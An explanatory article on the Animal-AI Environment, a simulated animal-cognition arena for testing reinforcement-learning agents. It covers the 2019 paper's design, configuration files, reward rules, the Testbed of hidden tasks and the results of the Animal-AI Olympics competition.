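# The Animal-AI Environment (Beyret et al., 2019): building, training and testing in a virtual animal-cognition laboratory

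## What the paper proposed and why

The Animal-AI Environment (Animal-AI) is a free, open-source simulation for testing artificial agents with the kinds of experiments that psychologists run on animals. It consists of a small, fenced 3D arena, simple objects (walls, ramps, tunnels, boxes, and balls that represent food), and a programming interface through which a learning program receives observations of the arena and controls a body in it. Beyret et al. (2019) presented the software and argued that AI research needed something like it. They modeled their approach on comparative cognition, which compares the mental abilities of animal species, mainly through controlled experiments.

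By 2019, programs outplayed people at chess, Go, StarCraft II and a range of Atari games, but researchers had mostly tested them on the situations they had trained on, or on close variants. On such a test, a program that has some grasp of how the game works can get the same score as one that has stored responses that happen to fit. Beyret and colleagues wanted tests that would distinguish between the two.

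### How the programs learn, and what a high score hides

Most of the successes they had in mind came from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the program, or agent, receives an observation (in a video game, usually the pixels on the screen) and picks an action. The game then advances one step and returns a new observation and a number, the reward. An episode is one complete attempt, which lasts until the game ends or time runs out. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the agent to pick actions that increase the total reward over a whole episode.

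CoinRun, a simple platform game, has all of these parts. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built it at OpenAI and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The agent controls a character who starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which carries the only reward. The episode ends when the character reaches the coin, dies, or has taken 1,000 steps.

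This procedure does not require the agent to learn anything that holds outside its training levels. To measure how much this matters, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, then tested them on new ones. With fewer than 4,000 training levels, the agents did substantially worse on the new levels than on the training levels, and a gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The common benchmarks of the time could not have shown this gap, because researchers usually trained and tested agents on the same levels.

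*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reported that training agents on an endless supply of computer-generated levels helps them generalize, but that they can then overfit "on a higher level", to the kind of level the generator makes. Beyret and colleagues had the same worry, because new test levels usually come from the same random process as the training levels, so the agent has already seen many levels very like them.

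Matthew Crosby, who led the project, traced the idea to conversations with researchers in animal intelligence. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2019 that an animal in a strange contraption will often work out how to get the food, whereas an AI system trained for one task and then moved to a new setting "just fails to behave". *The Animal AI Olympics*, by Crosby, Beyret and Halina, gives AlphaZero as an example. AlphaZero could learn to play many board games better than any human, but it needed extensive retraining for each new game and a different form of input for some.

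Crosby also described an experiment that shows what a better test might look like. An experimenter repeatedly hides food under cup A, and the animal learns to fetch it there. Then the experimenter puts the food under cup A once more, takes it out in full view, and moves it to cup B. Chimpanzees and some other animals go straight to B, but many animals go back to A. Before the switch, nobody could have told the two groups apart, because both had collected the food every time.

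### What an animal experiment has to get right

Beyret and colleagues take three design principles from comparative cognition. First, an experiment may assume only basic functions that the animal plainly has or has already shown, such as moving, recognising shapes and colours, and wanting the reward. Second, beyond these functions, the animal must need the ability under study to succeed. Third, the experimenter must remove or control for every other way to succeed, such as following the smell of food in a maze, and allow for differences in personality and motivation.

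Their example is the eight-arm radial maze, which the psychologists Olton and Samuelson introduced in 1976 to study memory in rats. Its arms extend from a central platform like the spokes of a wheel. In the original task, as *Olton, David (1943-1994)* describes it, the experimenter fills a food cup at the end of every arm once a day, so a rat forages best by entering each arm only once.

Experimenters would learn little from recording only whether the rat finds food, because a rat that wandered at random would find plenty. In its first eight choices, such a rat would enter an average of 8 × (1 − (7/8)^8), or about 5.25, different arms. The rat's errors are the useful evidence. If it keeps returning to arms it has already emptied, it is probably not keeping track of where it has been. Two rats with equally poor totals may still have different problems, which experimenters can distinguish by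 putting food in only three of the arms, the same three in every session. According to *Rodent maze studies*, a review of the field, a first visit to an arm that never holds food then counts as an error of reference memory (what stays true from session to session), and a second visit to any arm counts as an error of working memory (what has happened in this session).

A perfect run also doesn't prove that an animal remembers where it has been, because the animal could empty the maze by always taking the next arm clockwise. This is the reason for the principle about other explanations and for Olton's follow-up experiments, which established that the rats did remember the locations of the arms they had visited.

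A later paper by the same team, *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020), describes two further precautions. Experimenters often record only an animal's first encounter with a new set-up. They also test one skill in several set-ups that call for different movements, so that an animal cannot pass by repeating a learned sequence.

### Five habits of AI benchmarks

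Set against these standards, the AI benchmarks of 2019 looked odd to Beyret and colleagues. They listed five common characteristics and said that Animal-AI would challenge all of them:

1. Designers pitch a new challenge slightly beyond what current systems can do.
2. They avoid tasks that look like toy problems, even when no AI system can solve them.
3. Where a benchmark contains many tasks, researchers often retrain the same algorithm for each one, so no single trained agent ever faces the whole set.
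4. Only a few recent platforms test one agent, without retraining, on tasks that differ from its training, and the difference is not always large.
5. Most benchmarks set a task to complete and do not identify the ability that the task is supposed to measure.

The most telling of these complaints is that benchmark designers avoid toy problems. Fetching food from behind a barrier looks trivial to a human observer, so a designer looking for an impressive challenge would pass over it, but it is a standard test in comparative cognition. The complaint about unnamed abilities has a longer history, since José Hernández-Orallo, one of the co-authors, had published a paper in 2017 on moving AI evaluation from tasks to abilities.

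The 2020 version replaces the list's point about incremental challenges with an objection to benchmarks that borrow existing games. It also objects to reducing behaviour to one performance score, and concedes that tests of a single agent on many tasks were becoming more common.

The paper compares Animal-AI with several platforms from other groups already working on parts of the problem. One of these, CoinRun, tests agents on unseen levels, but every level poses the same problem of getting to the coin. Cobbe and colleagues deliberately drew its training and test levels from the same distribution so that they could measure overfitting cleanly. In Animal-AI, a developer can train an agent on one sort of layout and test it on a completely different sort.

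DeepMind Lab (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) is a closer relative. It is a 3D world built on the engine of the shooting game Quake III Arena, with levels for exploring mazes, gathering fruit and playing laser tag. Beyret and colleagues considered it suited mainly to large navigation problems and tests with visual cues, and they wanted small experiments in which an agent has to reason about how objects roll, fall and block one another. The two platforms differ more in emphasis than in kind, since researchers could write their own levels for DeepMind Lab and its makers already listed tasks inspired by neuroscience experiments. The physics was a more practical reason to build something new. *Unity* (2018), the paper on the toolkit that Animal-AI runs on, called DeepMind Lab's physics "primitive" and its engine dated, although this was the judgment of another platform's developers.

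The contrast is sharper with bsuite, a set of small diagnostic tests from DeepMind, because bsuite also measures named abilities. In the memory test from *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), the agent sees a single value, either +1 or −1, at the first step and must give it back at the last step, up to 100 steps later. The test has no visual scene and no space to move through. One of the agents they tested did well up to 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that. They traced this limit exactly to its training method, which had carried information back over only 30 steps.

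Animal-AI gives up some precision in identifying why an agent fails. An agent that has to remember where food went must also recognise the food from pixels and steer a body towards it, so a failure may come from poor perception or steering as easily as from poor memory. Beyret and colleagues accepted this because animals' abilities also depend on perception and movement. A failed memory test in Animal-AI is therefore weak evidence of poor memory until the same agent has passed simpler tests of seeing and moving.

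### The playground

Animal experiments can take basic functions for granted. A rat placed in a maze can already run and see the walls, and it already wants food. An untrained program has not yet learned that a wall will stop it, that a box will slide when pushed, or that a green ball brings reward. If such a program fails a test of, for example, object permanence (knowing that a thing still exists when it is out of sight), the failure is not evidence about object permanence.

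Beyret and colleagues propose a "playground", a training arena with the same kinds of objects as the tests, where an agent can learn these basics beforehand. Animal laboratories also prepare their subjects. They let rodents get used to the maze, sometimes with food scattered in it, and teaching them to dig for a reward can take up to a week, according to *Rodent maze studies*. But the rodent needs those few days only to learn one habit, on top of what it already has from evolution and its own life, while the agent has to get all of it from the playground.

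Nobody knew in 2019 what a good playground should contain, and the paper prescribes no playground, training task or order of lessons. Developers may use any layout. The team built a competition around the software, the Animal-AI Olympics, in which they gave entrants a few sample layouts and told them that designing new ones was part of the challenge. Entrants could also swap layouts with one another. They could not see the tests, but every test used only objects that were available for training.

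Training in Animal-AI is open-ended play in the sense that the developer is free to choose the layouts. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent pursues whatever reward the layout offers rather than playing of its own accord. However, Beyret and colleagues describe part of the problem as finding ways to learn without explicit direction from a reward, and Crosby, Beyret and Halina hoped to attract curiosity-based methods, which give an agent an incentive to explore for its own sake.

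### Who built it, and when

According to the timeline on the Animal-AI website, the work began in January 2019 under Crosby (now surnamed McGill), then a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial College London and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Benjamin Beyret, the paper's first author, also at Imperial, joined that month to help develop the environment and the competition.

Of the other four authors, Murray Shanahan, at Imperial, and Hernández-Orallo, at the Universitat Politècnica de València, work on AI. Marta Halina is a philosopher of science at Cambridge, and Lucy Cheke is in Cambridge's Department of Psychology. Cheke has stayed with the project the longest. Voudouris, Slater and Cheke (2023) describe a later version of the software in *The Animal-AI Environment*.

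The first public version, 0.1.0, came out in April 2019. The website's timeline gives 1 April, but that looks like a placeholder, because Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, dates the code repository to 30 April. GoodAI, the Prague company that partnered in the competition, published *Animal-AI Olympics, training environment released!* (2019) on 1 May. Over the next two months the developers added moving food and a way to switch off the lights, and changed the agent's body from a cube to a ball. Version 1.0 and the competition launched on 1 July. Beyret submitted the paper on 12 September and a revised version six days later, while entrants were still training their agents and the tests were secret.

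## Setting up an experiment in the arena

Version 1.0 gives every user the same arena, simulated body and set of objects, whether they are training an agent or writing a test for one. Users build an experiment by choosing objects, placing them and setting a time limit in a short text file called a configuration.

### The arena and the body

The arena is a square, 40 units on each side, with a tiled floor and a wooden fence. Beyret and colleagues treat one unit as a metre. The x-axis runs from left to right, the y-axis upwards, and the z-axis from the near fence to the far one, so the middle of the floor is at (20, 0, 20).

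The agent is a blue ball of diameter 1, with a black spot marking its front. At each step it receives a colour image from a single camera, at any resolution from 4 × 4 to 512 × 512 pixels, and its own speed forwards, sideways and upwards. It then picks one of nine actions, which combine a push (forwards, backwards or neither) with a turn (6 degrees left, 6 degrees right or none). A full turn takes 60 steps. A push applies a force rather than moving the ball a fixed distance, so where the ball ends up also depends on friction, drag and collisions.

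Beyret and colleagues kept the agent's body simple to avoid confounding factors. An agent with a jointed arm could fail a reasoning test just because it had not learned to control its fingers. Limiting the agent's senses also helps, since an agent that cannot smell cannot follow a scent to the food.

The agent cannot jump, grasp or lift. Many animal tests of tool use require the subject to pick up a stick or pull a string, and in Animal-AI pushing has to replace both. Voudouris and colleagues describe a version of the string-pulling experiment that the task designers adapted to this limit. The food lies in a zone that the agent must not touch, and only one of the available objects, a U-shaped block, can pull it out. The agent still has to work out which object will bring the food within reach, but the test no longer measures skill in handling the object.

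### Seven classes of object

Apart from the agent, everything in the 2019 arena belongs to one of seven classes.

| Class | Size and mass | Use in an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Spheres | Diameter 1 to 5, mass 1 | Food, or something harmful to avoid |
| Zones on the floor | 1 to 40 a side | Traps, holes and electrified floors |
| Walls, opaque or transparent | Up to 40 long and 10 high | Barriers, mazes and hiding places |
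| Ramps | Up to 40 long and 10 high | Routes up to a higher level |
| Tunnels, opaque or transparent | 2.5 to 10 in each direction | Passages, or tubes with food inside |
| Boxes | 0.5 to 10 in each direction, mass 1 or 2 | Obstacles that the agent can push aside |
| L- and U-shaped blocks | 3 to 20 long, mass 3 | Tools for moving other objects |

Food comes as green and gold spheres. Touching a green sphere ends the episode, while touching a gold one ends it only if it is the last gold sphere and the arena has no green one. Experimenters can therefore recreate the eight-arm radial maze by placing a gold sphere at the end of each arm. If an arena holds both colours, the agent does best to collect the gold first, so the order in which it collects them is informative. Red spheres carry a negative reward and end the episode. All three kinds can start the episode already moving, and they can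 roll down ramps and out from behind walls.

The two kinds of zone correspond to different pieces of laboratory equipment. A red "death zone" ends the episode, like a hole that the animal falls into. An orange "hot zone" is like an electrified floor. The agent loses reward for as long as it stays there, but the episode continues.

Transparent walls and tunnels can keep food visible but out of direct reach. In the detour task, which Beyret and colleagues use as an illustration, food sits inside a tube and the animal has to go around to an open end to get it.

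The experimenter can also switch off the lights, which makes the agent see a black image. This serves the same purpose as the screen an animal researcher puts in front of an apparatus to hide something briefly. Only the image changes, so food that was rolling when the lights went out keeps rolling. With a list such as [5, 10, 15], the lights start on and switch off or back on at each listed step. A single negative number, such as [-20], switches them every 20 steps for the whole episode.

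### The reward rule

Touching food earns a reward equal to its diameter, and touching a red sphere brings a penalty equal to its diameter. In an episode with a limit of T steps, the agent also loses 1/T at each step, so it loses exactly 1 if it uses all the time, whatever the limit. Voudouris and colleagues compare this time penalty to withholding food before an experiment so that the animal hurries to find some, though they add that studies of great apes now often use especially desirable food instead.

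The simplest arena in the 2019 paper contains one wall and one piece of food, a green sphere of diameter 2, and has a limit of 250 steps. Each step lowers the score by 1/250, or 0.004. An agent that reaches the food at step 100 scores 2 − 100/250 = 1.6. Reaching it on the last step gives a score of about 1, and never reaching it gives −1. No score can fall between −1 and 1, so in this arena you can tell from the score of a single episode whether the agent found the food.

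An agent loses 1 point when it touches a death zone. If the same arena had a death zone, an agent that rolled into it at step 10 would score −1.04, only slightly worse than an agent that wandered until time ran out.

The reward for each step in a hot zone is min(−10/T, −0.00001), where T is the episode's step limit. With a limit of 250 steps, the penalty is 0.04 per step, ten times the ordinary penalty. (The 2019 paper lists the two penalties separately, which would make the total 0.044, while Voudouris and colleagues describe the loss as ten times that from time alone.) Ten steps across a hot zone therefore reduce the reward about as much as a detour of 100 steps, and an experimenter can adjust the layout so that the shortcut gives a higher or lower reward than the detour. The −0.00001 applies only if the limit is over a million steps or there is no limit. Setting the limit to 0 removes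 both the limit and the ordinary time penalty, so the episode ends only when the agent touches something that ends it.

### A configuration, setting by setting

The file for the one-wall arena is in YAML, a plain-text format that people can read and edit without special software. It has four parts:

- `t: 250` is the time limit in steps.
- `Wall` has the position x: -1, y: 0, z: 10, the rotation 90, and the size x: 1, y: 5, z: 9. This makes a wall 1 unit thick, 5 high and 9 long, turned so that its length runs across the arena, 10 units from the near fence.
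- `GoodGoal` is the green food. Its position is x: -1, y: 0, z: 35, near the far fence, and its size is 2 in every direction.
- `Agent` has the position x: -1, y: 1, z: 5, between the near fence and the wall.

Animal-AI replaces a value of -1 with a random number. In this file, x is -1 for the wall, the food and the agent, so each lands somewhere new between the left and right fences in every episode. Sizes and rotations can be randomised the same way. For the height y, however, -1 puts the object on the ground, according to *Arena Configuration Files*, the guide that came with Animal-AI's 2019 release. Leaving a setting out randomises all its values. The file gives no colour for the wall and no rotation for the agent, so the wall changes colour between episodes and the agent may start with its back to the food.

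This variety is useful for training, and Beyret and colleagues wrote the file as the first lesson in a navigation curriculum. The file would be a poor test of whether an agent can get around a wall, because the wall spans only 9 of the arena's 40 units of width and in many episodes will stand well to one side of the agent's path. To make it a test, an experimenter would replace all three random values with the same number, say 20, and turn the agent to face the wall.

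For each type of object in the file, the software makes as many copies as there are entries in the longest of its lists of positions, sizes, rotations and colours, so adding a colour can add an object to the arena. The software fills any gaps in the lists at random. In another example from the paper, the file lists three colours for a tunnel and no other settings, which produces three tunnels in random places.

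### How a set-up goes wrong

The 2019 software still runs with most configuration mistakes. It ignores an object whose name is misspelt, changes an out-of-range size to the nearest permitted one, and leaves out an object positioned outside the fence.

The software places objects in the order the configuration file lists them. No two may overlap at the start, though one may hang above another and fall onto it. If an object whose settings are all fixed would overlap an earlier one, the software leaves it out. If any of the object's settings is random, the software tries again with new values up to 20 times before skipping the object.

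Twenty tries are plenty to place an item in an open arena. If half of all random spots are free, the chance of failing every time is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. If only one spot in ten is free, the chance is (9/10)^20, or about 12%. The arena fills up as the software works down the file, so the last items in a long file are the most likely to be left out. The most crowded arena that Beyret and colleagues print has 14 walls, each with one random coordinate, and its file lists the food first. The files with one and three walls list the food after the walls.

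A missing object can change what a test measures. An agent can pass a detour task without making a detour if the wall is missing. If the food is missing, no agent can pass, and the best possible score is −1. If the experimenter has also removed the time limit, the episode never ends. In 2019, the software placed the agent last. If something already occupied the agent's position, the software cleared the arena and started again.

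A designer can check an arena by playing it by hand. In play mode, a person steers the ball with the W, A, S and D keys, switches between the agent's view and a view from above with C, and resets the arena with R. The view from above shows whether every object is present. If the file contains random values, it is worth pressing R a few dozen times, because an object that is missing in 12% of episodes will usually be present in the first. (According to the Animal-AI Olympics notes, R sometimes does nothing and needs a second press.) The agent's view shows whether food that the designer meant to hide is visible over the top of a wall. Steering the ball to the food proves that the task is possible within the time limit, and the player can compare the score in the corner with the agent's.

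### The software underneath

Animal-AI is built on three existing pieces of software. Unity, a commercial video game engine, draws the arena and simulates how objects fall, roll and collide. ML-Agents, Unity's machine learning toolkit, carries observations and actions between the Unity program and a learning program written in Python. OpenAI's Gym is a set of conventions for the Python side, in which a program calls `reset` to begin an episode and `step` to send an action and get back the next observation and reward. Many published learning algorithms were already written to use those two commands, so developers could connect them to Animal-AI with little extra work.

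The team built the arena, the objects and the configuration system. They described their Python library as almost identical to version 0.7 of ML-Agents, except that it lets users change the arena between episodes. A developer can use this to move an agent to harder layouts as it improves. One running copy of the program can also hold several arenas, each with its own agent and layout, to collect experience faster.

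From the start, developers could download the Python code and ready-made programs for Linux, Mac and Windows, which were enough to build any layout from the existing objects. Changing the objects required the Unity source files. The team published those files a month into the competition because so many people had asked for them, according to Animal-AI Olympics' *AnimalAI-Environment*, and warned that it had no resources to support them.

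Ecosyste.ms' *AnimalAI-Olympics* entry lists the 2019 code under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, even commercially, as long as they keep the notices. The current main repository has the same licence. The catalogues list different licences for the separate Python package. *Animal-AI Python API* gives Apache 2.0 for an older version, while DepScope's *animalai* gives MIT, a shorter licence that is about as permissive, for a version from 2026. Anyone who plans to redistribute the package should check the licence file in their own copy.

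### What a user finds in late 2026

The current Animal-AI Python package is version 6.2.0, which downloads build 4.4.0 of the Unity program by default. Its package page gives no release date, but it came out after 10 April 2026, when DepScope still listed 6.1.1 as the latest version. The package has required Python 3.14 or later since version 6.0.0. The 2019 release ran only on Python 3.6, so old training code will need changes to run on the current version.

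The basic rules have changed less than the code. In Voudouris and colleagues' February 2025 description, the arena still measures 40 by 40, the agent is still a ball of diameter 1 (now with the face of a hedgehog, a panda or a pig), and each step still reduces the reward by 1/T. The nine actions, the range of camera resolutions, the hot-zone formula and the use of -1 are also unchanged.

The main change to the old rules is that the software now places the agent first, wherever it comes in the file. When two objects clash, the software now moves one of them to another part of the arena instead of leaving it out. This avoids tests with no food, but a misplaced wall is harder to spot than a missing one. Two newer aids help: an on-screen count of the objects in the arena, available since build 4.0.0, and a separate design tool that draws a red border around overlapping objects.

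Several additions allow experiments that were awkward or impossible in 2019. The frozen start is the most useful for tests of memory. It lets the experimenter hold the agent still for a set number of steps, without any loss of reward, while food rolls behind a wall. Before, an agent could move away during the demonstration, and might have failed the test only because it had been facing the other way. Build 4.2.0 also added an open-topped box for hiding food in the same kind of test.

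Other new objects are based on laboratory studies of learning. Pressing a button can make food appear, with a probability the experimenter sets, as in the chambers where rats press a lever for pellets. Dispensers release food through a hatch, and trees drop it like fruit. Signs display arrows, letters or patterns, so an experimenter can test whether an agent learns that a certain symbol means food. Grey decoy spheres are worth nothing, and some food gains or loses value over time. A setting called `mergeNextArena` joins several arenas into one episode, so an experimenter can test whether an agent applies what it learned in the first arena to the second.

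Instead of camera images, agents can now receive the results of rays that fan out horizontally from the body, each giving the type and distance of the object it hits. Rays make learning faster and help to distinguish poor vision from poor memory. If an agent with rays passes a memory test and a similar agent with a camera fails it, poor vision is the more likely cause. According to Voudouris and colleagues, turning the lights off blanks the rays as well as the image, but according to Animal-AI's *Detailed Arena Config Guide* the rays keep working. Experimenters should check which is true of their build before drawing conclusions about memory from tests in the dark.

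Two of the latest additions are still limited. Version 6.2.0 of the package allows several agents in one arena, optionally in teams, which Beyret and colleagues had planned in 2019 to study social learning. Multi-agent arenas do not yet work in play mode or through Gymnasium, the successor to Gym. Version 6.1.0 added a prototype connection for language models, which handles only one agent at a time.

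A configuration file from 2019 needs few edits. Build 4.1.0 renamed the time limit from `t` to `timeLimit`, and the team provides a script that makes the change. A newer setting, `passMark`, sets the reward that counts as a pass. For the one-wall arena, any value between 0 and 1 would work, since every agent that reaches the food scores at least 1. The arena then needs another check from above, because an object that the 2019 software would have left out may now be in the agent's way.

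## Training freely and testing on hidden tasks

Developers using Animal-AI as intended choose both the learning algorithm and the training arenas. The finished agent is then tested, unchanged, on tasks that nobody outside the organising team has seen. Beyret and colleagues called this a new paradigm in AI evaluation.

The tests have to be secret because developers can train their agents however they like, and a developer who knew the tests could copy them into the training set. Crosby, Beyret and Halina also wanted the tests to resemble animal experiments, in which the animal doesn't know the task in advance. Crosby told IEEE Spectrum that the agents would have encountered the objects in training but would have to use them in different ways.

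### The maze experiment

Beyret and colleagues tried the idea on a small scale with mazes. They trained two agents with the same settings, using PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The "maze agent" trained on randomised 2 × 2 mazes. The "curriculum agent" trained on randomly scattered walls instead of mazes. It started with the one-wall arena described above and moved to a level with more walls each time it reached an 85% success rate over 600 episodes.

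Beyret et al. repeated each kind of training with four random seeds, then tested only the best agent from each on four types of maze. The food was worth 2, and an agent that never reached it scored −1.

| Test maze | Maze agent: success | Maze agent: average reward | Curriculum agent: success | Curriculum agent: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 99% | 1.82 | 64% | 0.70 |
| 3 × 3 | 78% | 1.18 | 70% | 0.92 |
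| Scrambled | 55% | 0.51 | 53% | 0.40 |
| Circular | 41% | 0.12 | 39% | 0.03 |

A conventional benchmark would have included only the 2 × 2 mazes, where the maze agent led by 99% to 64%. On the circular maze, its lead fell from 35 points to 2. Most of its advantage was therefore specific to the mazes it had trained on, which is the effect Beyret and colleagues wanted to expose.

They also stress that the curriculum agent's score fell much less between the easiest test and the hardest (25 points against 58). But it started from a lower score and never outscored the other agent. They don't report how many episodes each percentage is based on. With 100 episodes, each success rate near 40% would have a standard error of about 5 points, so a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance. They also tested only one agent of each kind, so another seed might have reversed the order. The experiment is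 good evidence that a score on familiar mazes overstates an agent's skill at mazes in general, but it doesn't provide any evidence that varied training produces a better navigator.

When it succeeded, the maze agent was faster on average than the curriculum agent on all four types of maze, even where the two succeeded about equally often. Their speeds can be calculated from the average reward A and the success rate s. If every failed episode loses the full 1 point, successful episodes took on average a share 3 − (1 + A)/s of the time limit. This is about 15% for the maze agent and 34% for the curriculum agent on the 2 × 2 mazes, and about 27% and 36% on the circular maze.

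The published settings show that Beyret and colleagues had switched off recurrence, the mechanism that lets a network carry information from one step to the next. Neither agent could therefore remember its route, so these scores measure something closer to steering than to spatial memory.

### A score belongs to the algorithm and its training

The two maze agents shared an algorithm, so apart from luck the difference between them comes from their training arenas. Most comparisons will be harder to interpret. Beyret and colleagues imagine one agent trained with PPO on curriculum A and another trained with Rainbow, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, on curriculum B. If the PPO agent passes more tests, PPO may be the better algorithm or A the better curriculum, and one cannot tell which from the scores. They conclude that such a comparison is between combinations of algorithm and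 curriculum.

Training each algorithm on each curriculum would only partly solve this problem. If an agent must reach 85% success before moving to the next level, fast and slow learners get different experience from the same files. Developers will also usually have adjusted the arenas to suit one algorithm.

Psychologists have a similar difficulty with animals, whose results depend on their evolution, upbringing, previous training and familiarity with the apparatus. Beyret and colleagues borrow the psychologists' partial remedy, a test battery that examines each skill with many different tasks. Agents are easier to test than animals, so an AI battery can be far larger. An agent that passes only a few tests has probably overfitted or been lucky, but success across many layouts is harder to attribute to either. A battery doesn't separate the algorithm's contribution from the curriculum's, so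 readers also need to know how the developer trained the agent.

### The Testbed

The team's test battery, the Testbed, contains 300 tasks. Each has three variants, which differ in details such as the agent's starting position or the size of the food, so there are 900 configurations in all. An agent passes a configuration if its total reward reaches the threshold set for it. The designers generally set the threshold so that an agent passes by collecting as much food as the layout allows.

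The 2019 paper sorts the tasks into ten categories of 30. Five cover the basics: fetching food from an otherwise empty arena, choosing the better reward, getting around obstacles, avoiding harmful things, and spatial reasoning. The other five are:

- robustness, with familiar problems in unfamiliar colours or under an unexpected roof
- internal models, where the lights go out and the agent has to continue in the dark
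- object permanence, where food moves out of sight
- numerosity, where the agent has to pick the place with the most food
- causal reasoning, where it has to plan ahead, usually by using an object as a tool.

In an animal laboratory, the researcher can end a trial once the animal has chosen between two bowls. No experimenter steps in during a Testbed test, so the Testbed uses blue platforms to make the choice final. An agent can roll off a platform but cannot climb back onto it.

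Crosby and colleagues later regrouped the same 900 configurations into twelve types, most named after animal experiments. They split the five basic categories into introductory tests, Y-mazes, detours, radial mazes, spatial elimination (working out where food must be from where it isn't), delayed gratification, and support and gravity. Causal reasoning became tool use and gained 36 configurations with ramps and boxes. They kept the other four categories at 90 configurations each but renamed robustness "weak generalisation".

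The cylinder task is a detour task in which food sits inside a tube. The tube lies crosswise to the agent, with openings at the left and right ends. If the tube is transparent, an agent that drives straight at the food hits the wall. It has to move away from the food to reach an opening. Researchers use the task with animals to measure self-control, since the animal must suppress the urge to reach directly for food it can see. The Testbed has nine cylinder configurations, some with opaque tubes, which leave no visible food to resist.

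The delayed gratification task is based on experiments in which great apes wait to take a bowl of food while someone slowly adds more. In the Animal-AI version, a green ball lies within reach and a gold one starts out of reach, then rolls towards the agent along rails or down a ramp. Touching the green ball ends the episode, so the agent has to wait to get the gold one.

Suppose both balls are worth 2 and the limit is 500 steps. An agent that takes the green ball at step 50 scores 2 − 0.1 = 1.9. An agent that waits, takes the gold ball and then reaches the green one at step 250 scores 4 − 0.5 = 3.5, so with a pass mark of 3, only the agent that waits would pass.

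Passing a delayed-gratification test doesn't prove that an agent has self-control. Crosby and colleagues ran a simple hand-coded agent on the Testbed as a baseline. It adds up the coloured pixels on the left and right of its view, then steers towards food and away from harmful objects. It can't decide to wait, yet it passed 32.1% of the delayed-gratification tests. The ten leading teams in the 2019 competition averaged 34%, according to the results page of the Animal-AI Olympics.

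### The 2019 competition

The Animal-AI Olympics was the first use of the whole procedure. The organisers had planned 100 tests but, as Digital Trends reported at the launch, raised the number to 300. About 60 teams took part over four months.

Entrants uploaded each agent as a Docker image, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. According to AnimalAI's *Submission*, the guide for entrants, the server sent the agent images of 84 × 84 pixels and the length of each episode (250, 500 or 1,000 steps), and allowed 80 minutes for all 300 tests. It also sent the rewards, so a program could in principle have kept learning from one test to the next. The procedure ruled out any further help from the developer.

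Teams received category names, short descriptions and, after each submission, their score in each category, according to GoodAI's *Animal-AI Olympics results* (2020). The scores leaked a little information about the hidden tasks, because with one valid submission a day, a team could collect about a hundred sets of scores and keep whichever changes raised them, without seeing a task. The final results cover all 900 configurations, which somewhat limits the effect of such tuning, though the variants of a task differ only slightly.

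At the halfway point, the leading entries passed around 40% of the tests. Beyret and colleagues put human performance close to 100%, and wrote that nematode worms can solve some of the easier tests while only animals such as crows and chimpanzees can solve the hardest.

According to Animal-AI's timeline, the organisers announced the results on 9 December 2019 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The best score in each row of the table comes from the entrant that did best on that type of task, so the column combines scores from several agents. The mean covers only entrants whose total score beat the hand-coded baseline.

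| Task type | Configurations | Baseline | Best | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 162 | 56.7% | 75.6% | 61.0% |
| Y-mazes | 69 | 72.5% | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| Detours | 45 | 0.0% | 31.1% | 17.5% |
| Radial mazes | 54 | 7.4% | 51.9% | 30.5% |
| Spatial elimination | 27 | 0.0% | 25.9% | 14.3% |
| Delayed gratification | 30 | 32.1% | 50.0% | 29.0% |
| Support and gravity | 27 | 40.7% | 44.4% | 30.6% |
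| Object permanence | 90 | 0.0% | 25.6% | 8.0% |
| Numerosity | 90 | 41.1% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Tool use | 126 | 0.8% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Weak generalisation | 90 | 26.7% | 54.4% | 35.0% |
| Internal models | 90 | 28.9% | 57.8% | 40.5% |

The baseline scores affect how the other scores should be interpreted. Steering by colour is enough to score 72.5% on Y-mazes, so the best score of 88.4% is weaker evidence of skill than it appears. The numerosity result is even weaker evidence, because the best entrants passed half the tests, and an agent that picks a side at random will be right half the time when a test offers two sides. The object-permanence score of 25.6% is low but more informative, because the baseline passed none of those tests.

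Scores for broad categories also obscure differences within them. Of the 45 detour configurations, nine are cylinder tests and 36 use other barriers. The best entrant on the cylinders passed seven of the nine, while the best on the other barriers passed only 12 of the 36. Three teams passed all nine T-maze tests, which the table includes under radial mazes. The best tool-use score was only 9.5%, or 12 passes in 126.

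### How the winner trained

Denys Makoviichuk won under the team name Trrrrr. The winning agent learned by PPO, like the two in the maze experiment, but it also had a memory. Its image-processing network fed into an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from step to step. According to Voudouris and colleagues, it trained for 70 million steps. The runner-up, ironbar, also used a customised PPO agent with its own curriculum, and trained it for 20 million steps.

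Makoviichuk designed training arenas by hand, leaving some values random, and trained the agent in them. Makoviichuk then ran the agent on a private set of tests, watched how it behaved, changed the algorithm, the arenas or the rewards to correct what had gone wrong, and repeated the process. One change was a small reward for upward speed, which made the agent seek out ramps. This behavior is useful in some of the hidden tests, but the reward came from a person's guess about what they would contain. The agent still did not get the best score on the ramp tests, which went to ironbar with 10 passes out of 27.

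The win therefore illustrates the confound that Beyret and colleagues described. It resulted from an algorithm, a set of arenas, a modified reward and a developer's diagnosis of the agent's mistakes, and the final score cannot show how much each contributed.

Crosby and colleagues also checked whether the top agents did well across categories or only in some. Leaving out the introductory tests, they compared each agent's average across categories with the standard deviation of its category scores. For an agent that passes everything in some categories and nothing in the rest, the standard deviation is √(m(1 − m)), where m is the average. At an average of 40%, that is 49 percentage points, while an agent with the same average but even scores would have a standard deviation near zero. The researchers drew a line between these extremes, and only Trrrrr and ironbar fell on the general side. Even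 so, the best agents reliably solved all the variants of a task only among the introductory tests and the mazes.

### When a failure misleads

The support-and-gravity tests involve falling food and food resting on other objects. They are based on experiments in which animals often search directly below the point where food was dropped, even when a sloping pipe has carried it sideways. The better entrants averaged 30.6% on these tests, ten points below the hand-coded baseline, so the agents may not have learned how things fall.

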